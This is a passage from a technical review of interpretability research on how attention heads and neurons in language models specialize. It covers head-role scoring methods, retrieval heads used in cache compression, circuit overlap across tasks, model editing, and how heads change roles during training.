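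Two dimensions captured 92% of the variation in these weights, and Kumar and colleagues found that the heads formed gradients along them. Heads further along the second dimension tended to attend over longer stretches of earlier text (correlation 0.65). Heads that earlier work had labelled specialized were spread along the whole first dimension but gathered at one end of the second, among middle-layer heads that attend to fairly recent words.

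As a control, shuffling the fitted weights among the heads of each layer reduced the variation captured by the first two dimensions to only 17%, and the strongest correlation with look-back distance to 0.26. So the way the model groups its outputs into heads matters. But this control can't distinguish a continuum from clusters, because shuffling would destroy either. Look-back distance could also rise along a dimension if the heads formed several groups with gaps between them. The gradients fit the continuum view and give a reason to test it, but they don't establish it.

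### The sieve bias score

Even if heads don't fall into natural groups, a researcher may want to say whether a head performs a role. In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) proposed one procedure for all roles, because earlier studies had used a different score and threshold for each. For every token, they list the tokens that a head with a given role should attend to, and they call this list a sieve. A local head's sieve might contain the five tokens within two places of the current one, while a syntactic head's sieve contains the token's grammatical partners.

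The score compares the average attention to tokens in the sieve with the average attention to all tokens. For head $h$, role $f$, token $t$ and input $I$, it is

$$\beta_h^f(t,I)=\frac{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t'\in S}\alpha_h(t,t')}{\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{t'\in I}\alpha_h(t,t')}=\frac{|I|}{|S|}\sum_{t'\in S}\alpha_h(t,t')$$

where $S$ is the sieve, $\alpha_h(t,t')$ is the attention from $t$ to $t'$, and the second form follows because a token's attention weights add up to one. A head that attends equally to everything scores 1. If the input has 50 tokens and the head gives 40% of its attention to a sieve of five, it scores 4.

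Pande and colleagues found that the average score over all heads, roles and inputs was about 2.8, so they set the threshold at the next whole number, 3. For each of four language tasks, they collected 1,000 scores per head and role, then tested whether the true mean was above the threshold:

$$z=\frac{\bar\beta-3}{s/\sqrt{1000}}$$

Here $\bar\beta$ is the average of the 1,000 scores and $s$ is their standard deviation. A head gets the role if $z$ is above about 1.64, which corresponds to a 5% false-positive rate.

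The test is meant to exclude heads whose average is above the threshold only because of very high scores on a few inputs. Suppose a head scores 1 on 900 inputs and 22 on the other 100. Its average is 3.1, but the scores vary so much that $z$ is only 0.5, so the head doesn't get the role. That seems right, since the head shows no preference on 90% of inputs.

However, the test only measures uncertainty about the average. With 20,000 inputs in the same proportions, $z$ would be 2.2 and the same head would pass. It would also pass with 1,000 inputs if the high scores were 30 instead of 22. To show whether a head performs its role consistently, a researcher should also report the median score or the share of inputs on which the head exceeds the threshold.

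Pande and colleagues observed that only 1.8% of their p-values fell between 0.05 and 0.95, and took this as a sign that the test gives clear results. But p-values can cluster near 0 and 1 even when scores are smoothly distributed, so the clustering does not show a gap between heads with a role and heads without one. If a head's scores have a standard deviation of 2, then with 1,000 inputs its p-value will fall between 0.05 and 0.95 only if its average is within about 0.1 of the threshold. If the heads' averages were spread evenly from 0 to 10, about 2% of them would be that close.

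The threshold is also stricter for shorter inputs when the sieve stays the same size. Pande and colleagues describe a score of 3 as three times the attention given to tokens outside the sieve, but the formula compares attention to the sieve with attention to all tokens, including those in the sieve. To score 3 with a five-token sieve, a head needs to give the sieve 15% of its attention in an input of 100 tokens, but 75% in an input of 20 tokens. In the shorter input, each sieve token then gets nine times as much attention, on average, as each token outside the sieve.

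The low maximum score is a problem for block heads, which attend within the current sentence. When an input has two sentences of equal length, the sieve covers half the tokens, so a perfect block head scores only 2. If the lengths differ, its average over all tokens is still 2. The paper nevertheless reports block heads, so the calculation presumably differed from the printed formula, perhaps by counting the padding at the end of each input.

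### Several roles in one head

Because Pande and colleagues tested each role separately, a head could have several or none. On average over the four tasks, only about 9% of heads had no role. About 71% of syntactic heads were also local, with a range of 42% to 89%. When the researchers divided the roles into nine narrower ones, one head in layer 7 had eight of them on a question-and-answer task, while another in the same layer had only one.

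These figures don't mean that most heads do several separate jobs. Grammatically related words are often adjacent, so the sieves overlap. A head that always attends to the previous token will score well on adjectives and nouns without being sensitive to grammar. Voita and colleagues used a distance baseline to guard against this.

The other common role, found in about 73% of heads, is attention to delimiters, the special tokens that mark the start of an input or the end of a sentence. Pande and colleagues mention an earlier hypothesis that the end-of-sentence marker serves as an attention sink. If so, many heads with a delimiter role and one other role have only one function, and attend to the delimiter when that function doesn't apply. In the census of GPT-2 Small, the evidence for multiple roles came from what heads output rather than where they attend.

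A scheme that allows several labels is still better than one that forces a choice, because a researcher can see the overlap and investigate it.

### Retrieval heads as a practical test

Retrieval heads, which find relevant information far back in the text, are a good test of what is lost by using a cut-off because engineers can measure the result. Methods such as DuoAttention and RazorAttention divide heads into two groups to shrink the cache of stored keys and values. Retrieval heads keep access to the whole text, while the other heads attend only to recent tokens and a few at the start.

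Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, built a method of this type called RTPurbo. To score heads, they put the same short passage at the beginning and end of a long document. The retrieval score is the average share of attention that tokens in the second copy give to the first:

$$R_h=\frac{1}{|N_2|}\sum_{t\in N_2}\sum_{j\in N_1}A_h(t,j)$$

Here $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the token positions of the two copies, and $A_h(t,j)$ is the attention from $t$ to $j$. A head scores 1 if all its attention from the second copy goes to the first. Like the prefix-matching score for induction heads, this score could miss looser matches, such as related passages with different wording.

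In two Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters, most heads had low scores and a fairly small number had high scores, mainly in the later half of the model. Scores were similar across documents, so Zhou and colleagues used a single document to rank the heads. In one of the models, they classed the top 210 of 1,536 heads as retrieval heads, which they call roughly 15%. The rest could attend only to the first four tokens and the latest 8,192.

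Doubling the share of heads classified as retrieval heads from 15% to 30% brought almost no improvement. Reducing it to 10% lowered accuracy from 88.2% to 79.3% on mathematics questions and from 76.8% to 70.2% on computer science questions, but only from 98.8% to 97.4% on a test of finding several similar facts hidden in a long text. The heads just below the 10% cut-off therefore seem to matter more for reasoning than for retrieval.

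The retrieval head category also combines very different heads. Zhou and colleagues counted how many tokens account for 90% of a retrieval head's attention in a text of about 64,000 tokens. The count was 21 for one head and 24,621 for another. They also compared three retrieval heads at three text lengths, and the order from narrowest to broadest was the same at each length.

The number of tokens a head uses also depends on the question. In one layer, with a text of about 32,000 tokens, retrieval heads used an average of 469 tokens to find a single fact and 2,462 to pick one out of several similar facts. A fixed budget for each head could reflect the stable differences between heads, but not these differences between questions.

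In RTPurbo, each retrieval head instead selects enough tokens to cover an estimated 90% of its attention. Zhou and colleagues compared this with a version that gives every retrieval head 4,096 tokens, and with RazorAttention set to the same 15% of heads. RULER and LongBench are collections of tests on long texts.

| Method | RULER, 32,000 tokens | RULER, 64,000 tokens | LongBench |
|---|---|---|---|
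| Full attention for every head | 89.7 | 86.2 | 53.8 |
| RazorAttention | 88.7 | 85.1 | 53.0 |
| RTPurbo, 4,096 tokens per retrieval head | 84.4 | 70.5 | 53.3 |
| RTPurbo, adaptive number of tokens | 90.0 | 85.5 | 54.2 |

Dividing heads into two classes lowered RazorAttention's score by only about one point on each test, which is strong evidence that a crude category can be good enough for engineering. Treating all retrieval heads alike did much more harm, since the fixed budget scored 15 points lower than the adaptive one on the longer RULER test. Adaptive RTPurbo's small advantage over RazorAttention is harder to interpret because RTPurbo trains the model's weights further, while RazorAttention involves no training.

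The two classes also don't perfectly match how models store keys and values. In many recent models, several heads share one set, and the model must keep everything that any of them needs. If eight heads shared each set and 15% of heads, scattered at random, were retrieval heads, about 73% of the sets would serve at least one retrieval head. Engineers deciding what to store therefore have to consider groups of heads as well as individual scores.

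### Costs and benefits

The retrieval results show why categories cause fewer problems in engineering than in explanation. An engineer can try several cut-offs and keep the one with the best balance of accuracy and memory, but a researcher who wants to know how many specialists a model contains has no such result to guide the choice. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) takes the engineering approach. It ranks all the heads in a model by a score, replaces a chosen share, and measures the effect on the model's predictions immediately and after further training.

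Labels make research easier to organize and compare. The survey *Attention heads of large language models* sorts the heads described in many papers into a four-stage scheme inspired by human thinking. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) counts the heads in each of 17 models whose attention profiles correlate at 0.50 or more with a template for repetition or novelty. The shared cut-off lets readers compare how common these heads are across models, even if 0.50 has no special meaning.

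Cutting scores into categories can greatly weaken a measured correlation. Suppose specialization scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.30 with the damage from ablation. If a researcher replaces the scores with two labels, split at the median, the correlation falls to 0.24. It is multiplied by $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$, the correlation between a bell-curve variable and its own median split. The researcher then needs about 1.6 times as many components to detect the relationship equally well. Labelling only the top 1%, the initial cut that Tang and colleagues made for language neurons, would reduce the correlation to 0.08. The loss is smaller if the components fall into two kinds and most of the variation within each kind is measurement error.

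| | Categories | Graded scores |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Easy to name, remember and search for | Hard to interpret without the formula and the list of conditions |
| Statistical testing | Can answer whether a head passes a fixed standard, but make relationships harder to detect | Use all the variation, but a few extreme values can distort averages |
| Sensitivity to the threshold | High unless the scores have a gap | None, though the formula and conditions still affect the result |
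| Lost information | Differences within a class, and how close a component is to the boundary | Whatever the formula leaves out, such as which condition a component serves |
| Multiple roles | Hidden if each head gets one label, visible if each role has its own test | Visible if each role has its own score |
| Engineering use | Suit choices between two options, such as full or limited memory | Allow engineers to test several cut-offs or vary the budget |

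Researchers can also give each component a probability of belonging to each group. Ostojic and Fusi illustrate this with a clustering method that gives neurons near the centre of a group a high probability of belonging to it and divides the probability more evenly for neurons between groups. In model X, the components that score 1.9 and 2.1 would then have similar probabilities of being specialists. Researchers still have to assume that the groups exist, because the method will fit two groups to a smooth distribution if they specify two.

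## What graded measures show about the division of labour

A model could use separate components for each task, use the same ones for every task, or share them only among related tasks. Scores for single components aren't enough to tell which, so researchers pick the most important components for each task, measure how much the selections overlap, and test how much ablating one task's selection harms performance on the others. The degree of sharing varies and depends heavily on the size of the unit studied.

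### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani compared circuits made of heads and MLP blocks with circuits made of neurons. They tested two versions of Gemma 2 2B, two of Llama-3.2-3B, and Qwen3-4B on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage (CopyColors), and an easy and a hard set of school science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge).

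As before, a task's circuit $S$ contains the units that rank in the top 10% on at least half of its 1,000 prompts. If $C_i$ is the set of top units for prompt $i$, reuse is the average share of that set that the circuit covers:

$$\mathrm{Reuse}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If each prompt's set of units were random, a given unit would appear in about a tenth of the sets. Almost no units would appear in at least half of them, so reuse would be near zero.

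High reuse shows that a circuit is consistent from prompt to prompt, but the same units might also appear in every other task's circuit. The specificity gap tests for this. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating task $B$'s circuit, the gap for task $A$ is

$$\mathrm{Gap}(A)=\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating one of the other five circuits lowers it by 20 points on average, the gap is 40 points. A gap of zero means that ablating a task's own circuit lowers accuracy on that task no more than ablating one of the other circuits does on average.

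The third measure, necessity, compares the accuracy lost by ablating a circuit with the accuracy lost by ablating a random set of other units of the same size and type. It is the difference between the two losses, divided by the original accuracy.

| Units | Attribution method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
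| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are therefore consistent but hardly specific, while circuits of neurons are specific but inconsistent. Both attribution methods show this contrast, although they often select different components.

The gap for EAP-IG is very small partly because its addition circuit includes nearly every MLP block. The circuit contains 24 of the 26 MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B and all 28 in Llama-3.2-3B. Removing that many blocks would probably ruin any task, which leaves little room for a difference between circuits. Necessity is also hard to interpret for Gemma, because the two MLP blocks outside the circuit are too few to form a random comparison set of the same size.

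The RelP results support this explanation. In Gemma 2 2B, RelP's circuits contain about 4 to 11 MLP blocks, and the average gap is 13.1 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, they contain about 11 to 25, and the average gap is 0.1 points. The models also differ in other ways, so ablating only the heads in each circuit would be a better test.

Heads and MLP blocks generally had low specificity, but addition was an exception. Li and Subramani split pairs of circuits into shared and exclusive parts, using only components that appeared for every prompt. Ablating the part exclusive to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks. Ablating the part exclusive to any of the other five tasks harmed the remaining tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

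The neuron circuit for the indirect-object task was an exception, since ablating it left accuracy unchanged. An experiment with sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across prompts also left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top features reduced the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between prompts. This fits the view that a function can persist while the units that carry it out change.

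Features were about as specific as neurons but were reused far less than heads and MLP blocks. Across all six tasks in Gemma 2 2B, average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, compared with at least 91% on every task for heads and MLP blocks. Most of the difference between features and neurons came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. The specificity gaps were almost equal, at 28.3% of the original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons, but feature circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons.

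### What all six tasks share

In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three heads appeared in all six EAP-IG circuits. Each circuit contained at least 16 of the 28 MLP blocks, so some overlap was inevitable. But if the blocks and heads in each circuit had been chosen at random, keeping their numbers the same, we would expect only about three blocks and almost no heads to appear in all six.

Li and Subramani looked at where the three heads attend from the last token of the prompt, using 16 prompts per task. The first head sends most of its attention to the marker that opens the text. The second splits its attention between that marker and the rest of the prompt, and gives the answer labels in multiple-choice questions more attention than most heads do.

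The third head sends 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, a larger share than 99.9% of the model's heads do. It sends 34% to the digits, 47% to the true and false values in Boolean logic, and 47% to the names in the indirect-object task. It could be performing one operation, such as finding the items that the answer depends on, but attention patterns alone can't establish that. Li and Subramani did not examine the 14 MLP blocks in the same way.

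### Heads that serve more than one task

An earlier paper, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), gives stronger evidence that two tasks can share an operation. It compares the indirect-object task with a task called Colored Objects in GPT-2 Medium. In Colored Objects, the prompt describes three objects of different colours, and the model must name the colour of one. Both tasks require the model to choose one of several items in the text and copy it.

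They traced the circuits with path patching and kept the top 2% of heads at each stage, the smallest cut-off that included the heads they had identified for both tasks. The two circuits shared 25 of their 32 distinct heads, or 78%. Of the rest, four appeared only in the indirect-object circuit and three only in the Colored Objects circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share about two heads.

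The circuits for the indirect-object task and Colored Objects used largely the same heads to detect repetition and copy the answer. They differed mainly in how the model guided the copying. In the indirect-object task, inhibition heads turn attention away from the repeated name, while in Colored Objects, other heads pass on which object the question is about. When Merullo and colleagues blocked those other heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, close to a random choice among three colours.

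The inhibition heads were active in Colored Objects too, but they didn't favour the wrong answers over the right one. Merullo and colleagues therefore made three inhibition heads and one negative mover head attend to the two wrong colours. This raised accuracy from 49.6% to 93.7%. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head raised it to 78.1%.

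These gains don't show that the model could have solved the task unaided, because the researchers supplied the information about which colours were wrong. The effect on later heads is better evidence, because after the researchers changed the inhibition heads, the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the correct answer. The inhibition heads therefore affected the mover heads as they do in the indirect-object task, even though the text was about coloured objects instead of people.

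Li and Subramani object that studies of this kind can't distinguish a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. This criticism is fair for the 78% figure, which covers only two tasks, but less convincing against the intervention, which tested a specific prediction about how the shared heads work together. Merullo and colleagues also point to a published number-comparison circuit in GPT-2 Small that shares almost no heads with the indirect-object circuit.

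In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) looked for a common core across many closely related tasks. They studied contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to repeat words from earlier in the prompt even when those words don't answer the question. For example, after "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", the model gives "Tokyo" a higher probability than it would without the first sentence. Niu and colleagues had earlier suggested that the heads behind this behaviour differ largely between relations, such as country and capital or object and colour.

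Zheng and Shi tested 19 relations in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads. For each relation, they used adjustable gates to find the 80 heads whose ablation best restored the model's preference for the correct answer over the distracting one. They ran another search on a mixture of all 19 relations.

The mixed list shared an average of 32.84 heads with each single-relation list, compared with 6.25 expected by chance. Each head on the mixed list therefore appeared on an average of 7.8 of the 19 single-relation lists, compared with 1.5 expected by chance. Zheng and Shi also report that 75 of the mixed list's 80 heads appeared on at least one single-relation list, but this is weaker evidence, since about 63 would do so by chance.

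Each ablation's score is the share of the lost preference that it restored. A score of 1 means the preference returned to the level it had without the distracting sentence.

| Heads ablated | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| List from the mixed search | 1.46 |
| List found for the same relation | 1.40 |
| List found for the same family of relations | 1.31 |
| Same family, without the heads on the mixed list | 0.96 |
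| Heads that single-relation searches rarely found | 0.08 |

Scores above 1 mean that ablation does more than cancel the distraction. The list found for a relation outperformed the average list on that relation by 0.51, while lists from unrelated families were 0.05 below average. Together with the table, these figures imply that a list from an unrelated family still had a recovery of about 0.84. The heads therefore matter for more than one relation, but not equally for all.

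The common core may be largely due to the shared form of the prompts. Each prompt has a true sentence followed by an incomplete one with nearly the same wording, so a head that copies what followed that wording the first time could act on all 19 relations. The results are evidence that one operation has many uses, but not that tasks requiring different operations share the same heads.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

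Testing many related and unrelated tasks together shows more of the division of labour. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) compared neurons across 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered four domains that correspond to separate networks in the human brain: language (eight tasks), formal reasoning in arithmetic, logic and code (20), physical reasoning (nine) and social reasoning (nine).

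Researchers scored each neuron by attribution with the ordinary gradient, comparing two versions of each problem. They took the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores for each task and measured the overlap between each pair of tasks as intersection over union, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. With 2,000 neurons per task, that means about 457 shared neurons within a domain and 117 across domains, compared with an average of two for random sets of the same size.

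Ablation gave a sharper contrast. For each pair of tasks, Han and colleagues replaced the activations of the neurons selected for one task while the model did the other. The replacement values came from a version of the second task's problem with a different answer.

| Neurons selected for | Average accuracy drop, other tasks in the domain | Average accuracy drop, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
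| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Han and colleagues report average drops of 25.9% within domains and 2.5% between them. Formal reasoning has a large influence on the first figure because it provides 380 of the 580 ordered pairs within domains. If every domain counted equally, the drop within domains would be about 19%, still much larger than the drop between them.

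A clustering algorithm told to find four groups also recovered the domains fairly well from the overlaps, without using the domain labels (an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This shows that the domains are a good way to divide the tasks into four, but not that four is the natural number of groups. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of the 46 tasks have not yet been tested in brain scanners, so the match with brain networks is partly an assumption.

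Similar prompts could produce some of this overlap. Seven of the nine physical-reasoning tasks use the same template with two worked examples, and many formal-reasoning tasks require a number as the answer. Tasks could therefore share neurons that handle a template or produce digits without sharing any reasoning. Han and colleagues address part of this concern by testing GPT-2, which could not solve the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. They also found that overlap was related to domain even after accounting for similarity in the prompts' meaning.

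Li and Subramani's neuron circuits had almost no overlap overall, which may reflect their choice of tasks rather than a conflict with these results. Four of their six tasks have no close relative in the set, although CopyColors shares its multiple-choice format with the science questions. The two sets of science questions are closely related, and their neuron circuits overlapped by 35% to 56%. No other pair exceeded 19% in any model.

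Differences in circuit size also limited the overlap. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG neuron circuit for ARC Challenge had 173 neurons and the one for CopyColors had 6,874. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the overlap would have been only 2.5%. Han and colleagues avoided this limit by selecting the same number of neurons for every task.

The addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B had 851 neurons and shared an average of 25 with each of the other circuits. This overlap of about 0.8% is close to zero but still above chance, since random circuits of the same sizes would have shared about nine neurons. Both studies found some sharing between unrelated tasks and much more between closely related ones.

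One remaining difference is that the small models barely shared neurons between addition and Boolean logic, which Han and colleagues would class together as formal reasoning. The small models answered only 57% to 88% of the Boolean problems correctly, when guessing would give about 50%, so their Boolean circuits may reveal little about how a model that has mastered the task would solve it. Arithmetic and logic may also share relatively few neurons in the larger models, since the average for formal reasoning includes many pairs of similar arithmetic tasks.

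### Checking an overlap against chance

The same percentage can be strong evidence of sharing in one study and no evidence in another. If each of two random sets contains a share $p$ of the units, their expected intersection over union is about

$$\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2}=\frac{p}{2-p}$$

For sets containing 0.1% of the neurons, this is 0.05%. For sets containing 40%, it is 25%.

*SelectInfer* (Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues, 2026) is a method for running language models on devices with little memory. It loads only 70% of the neurons in most layers, choosing them partly by task. To justify choosing by task, Kabakibo and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B on question answering, summarization and translation, and selected the 40% of neurons in each layer that were most active for each task. The selections overlapped by 24% to 26%, which they take as proof that each task has its own neurons.

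The paper doesn't define how it measures overlap, and the conclusion depends on the definition.

| Possible definition | Expected for two random 40% sets | What 24–26% would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the neurons in either set | 25% | No more sharing than chance |
| Share of each set | 40% | Less sharing than chance, so tasks tend to use different neurons |
| Share of all neurons in the layer | 16% | More sharing than chance |

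Only the second definition would support the claim, but it would be hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper, where the top 40% of neurons for different tasks overlap by 68% to 72%. Kabakibo and colleagues use the higher figure as evidence for general-purpose neurons, but the two descriptions appear to refer to the same comparison. Under the third definition, the figures would be nearly consistent, because a quarter of the layer is 62.5% of each task's top 40%.

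The higher figure is above chance under all three definitions, which is reasonable evidence for general-purpose neurons. The evidence for task-specific neurons is inadequate. The models did much worse with random neurons loaded than with the selected ones, but this shows only that some neurons matter more than others. To show that the selection is specific to a task, Kabakibo and colleagues would need to load the neurons chosen for translation and test the model on summarization.

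The mixed and single-relation lists in Zheng and Shi's study also have an intersection over union of about 26%, but chance would give only 4%. That baseline may be too low because it draws random heads from the whole model. If the important heads all lie in the same few layers, a fairer baseline would draw the random heads from those layers. Han and colleagues' reasoning neurons also lie mostly in the same middle and late layers. But if those layers made up a fifth of the model, the chance overlap would still be only about 0.25%, far below the 3.0% they found between domains.

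### Reusable operations or coarse units

Li and Subramani consider two explanations for why many tasks share a component. The component may perform one operation that all of the tasks need, or it may contain separate parts for separate tasks, which a researcher can't see when treating the component as a single unit.

Suppose an MLP block has 10,000 neurons, and addition uses 500 of them while the science questions use a different 500. The block would appear in both circuits, and ablating it would harm both tasks, although the tasks share no neurons. If each addition problem also used a different 500, the block would still appear in the circuit for every prompt, but few neurons would recur. Blocks would then show high reuse and low specificity, while neurons would show low reuse.

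For MLP blocks, the data fit this explanation quite well. For the same tasks and models, the specificity gap is close to zero when the units are blocks and heads, and almost 30 points when the units are neurons. If the blocks shared by all six tasks did the same thing with the same neurons for every task, the neuron circuits should have overlapped much more.

But a block can perform a general operation even if its individual neurons are specialized. For example, it could use different neurons for different facts while always performing the same kind of lookup. Tasks that needed different facts would then share few neurons, even though the block would still be a general-purpose store of facts. Low neuron overlap is therefore evidence that tasks don't reuse the same neurons, but not that the block lacks a general role.

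The evidence for reusable operations is better for heads. Merullo and colleagues showed that the circuit for one task predicted how heads affected one another in a different task. Shared heads alone could not have shown that an operation was reused, because a head can carry several unrelated behaviours. Researchers could extend the test to the three heads shared by all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B by checking whether each head uses the same output directions to pass on digits, truth values and names. If a head used unrelated directions and affected different later components in each task, the case for a single operation would be weaker.

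### Editing a model through its components

Model editing aims to change a particular fact or behaviour by altering a model's weights, while leaving the rest intact. Some methods change a matrix inside one MLP block. Li and Subramani warn that this may affect other behaviours if many tasks depend on the same matrix. They cite earlier findings that where a fact is located in a model does not reliably show where to edit it, and that edits often affect more than their target.

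The ablation experiments don't directly measure the risk that editing a shared block will harm other tasks, because ablation removes everything a block does, while an edit may change its response to only a few inputs. A low specificity gap therefore doesn't mean that every edit to a shared block will do widespread damage. But a block's presence in a task's circuit isn't evidence that an editor can change it without affecting other tasks.

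Neurons are more precise targets, but ablating them still harms other tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a task's own neuron circuit removed all accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% on the three multiple-choice tasks. Ablating another task's circuit still removed 26% to 31% on these four tasks. In the 46-task study, ablating neurons from another domain reduced performance by only 2.5% on average. That study used much larger models and ablated only 0.1% of their neurons, compared with about 0.9% in Gemma 2 2B. Selecting fewer neurons may have reduced the side effects. In Li and Subramani's data, the average EAP-IG gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points when they selected 30% of neurons for each prompt instead of 10%.

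Editing a model also requires units that do the same job on every prompt. In the indirect-object task, the neurons that recurred across prompts were not the ones the model needed to choose the name, so changing only those neurons would probably fail. Changing every neuron that matters for at least one prompt would involve many more neurons and could affect other tasks.

Searching on one narrow task may not find the components that are safest to change. Zheng and Shi ablated their lists of heads, then tested ordinary relation completion with no distracting sentence. The model performed almost as well as before when they ablated the mixed list, which includes a head only if ablating it reduces distraction across many relations. Ablating the single-relation lists did more damage on average. Zheng and Shi suggest that a search on one relation also picks up heads the model needs to complete that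 relation normally.

Li and Subramani note that their findings apply less directly to methods that adjust activations along a chosen direction instead of changing whole components. If a head writes names in one direction and digits in another, such a method could in principle change the names without affecting the digits.

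## What makes components specialize, and how they shift during training

Circuits and scores usually describe a finished model, but a component may switch from one job to another during training. Researchers can track this by saving copies of the model as it trains, called checkpoints, and measuring the same component in each.

### How precisely a head's weights are set

Wang and colleagues studied how heads differentiate by following all 16 heads of a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks, trained on real text. They used the refined local learning coefficient, which measures how much a head's weights can vary before the loss rises. The more directions the weights can move in without raising the loss, the less information it takes to specify what the head does.

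1. Take a checkpoint and freeze all the weights, $u^*$, except those of one head, $v^*$.
2. Sample many slightly altered versions $v$ of the head's weights, favouring versions that stay close to the original and keep the loss low.
3. Average the loss over these versions and compare it with the original loss:

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\ell_n(u^*,v)\big]-\ell_n(u^*,v^*)\Big)$$

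Here $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ samples, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling favours a low loss. The samples can come from the training text or from a chosen kind of data, such as code. "Refined" refers to this choice of weights and data.

In theory, the coefficient describes how fast the set of acceptable weight settings shrinks as the permitted rise in loss gets smaller. If halving a very small permitted rise leaves only an eighth of the acceptable settings, the coefficient is 3, because picking out a setting within the tighter limit takes three more bits of information.

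The estimate assumes that the loss is at a minimum, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Nobody knows the true values for transformers, so Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of two heads more than their exact values. The coefficient also doesn't measure breadth, since a head with a high value might store many facts about one subject. A researcher could build a response profile by calculating the coefficient on several kinds of data.

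### Heads that draw apart and trade jobs

The heads' coefficients followed similar curves early in training and then diverged. In the second layer, heads that follow a short rule, such as induction or closing a bracket, ended with low values. Heads that had memorized many multigrams ended with high ones. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens that need not be adjacent, such as "prevent … from".

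Heads with the same label also developed at different times. On code data, the code-leaning induction head's coefficient peaked several thousand steps after the other induction head's.

Wang and colleagues also discovered a circuit using the coefficient. They measured how much information each head held about simple multigrams by computing the coefficient with a one-layer transformer's predictions as the data. Partway through training, this measure began to fall relative to the ordinary coefficient, even in first-layer heads that still mainly predicted multigrams. The researchers suspected that these heads were storing less about simple phrases while starting to support heads in the second layer.

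They tested this on a second-layer head that closes brackets. When they replaced its input from the first-layer multigram heads with averages, the model got worse at closing nested brackets, starting at about the point in training when they expected the change. By the end of training, the same replacement had little effect on closing brackets without nesting. They call this cooperation between the layers the multigram circuit.

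Individual jobs moved between heads too. At 8,500 steps, one first-layer head predicted "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". By 50,000 steps, a second-layer head that had shown no sign of doing so earlier made this prediction instead, and the first-layer head predicted "ago" only at the end of words such as "Santiago". Another first-layer head initially completed words such as "transformation" and later supported the bracket-closing head.

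In the "ago" example, the function survived while the component responsible for it changed, as the third view predicts. But Wang and colleagues identified each head's functions from the 1,000 predictions that worsened most when they ablated it. A function could drop out of those 1,000 because ablation now affected other predictions more, even if the head still performed some of it. Measuring the effect of ablation on a fixed set of "ago" phrases at every checkpoint would show how completely the function moved.

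### Induction heads that become function-vector heads

Components also change roles in larger language models. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied how models learn a task from examples in the prompt, such as pairs of antonyms. They compared induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, with function-vector heads, whose outputs compactly encode the task.

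To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers among ten examples so that the prompt $\tilde p$ no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced the output of one head $a$ with its average on proper prompts for task $t$, written $\bar a^{t}$, and measured how much more probable the correct answer $y$ became:

$$S_{FV}(a)=f(\tilde p\mid a:=\bar a^{\,t})[y]-f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability the model gives to $y$. They averaged the score over 37 tasks.

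In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. By these final labels, the two kinds of head are almost entirely separate, but in most models the function-vector heads still ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

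Their training history may explain this. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia language models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became strong function-vector heads had earlier scored about as high on induction as the dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose, a change that can't be seen from labels assigned at the last checkpoint.

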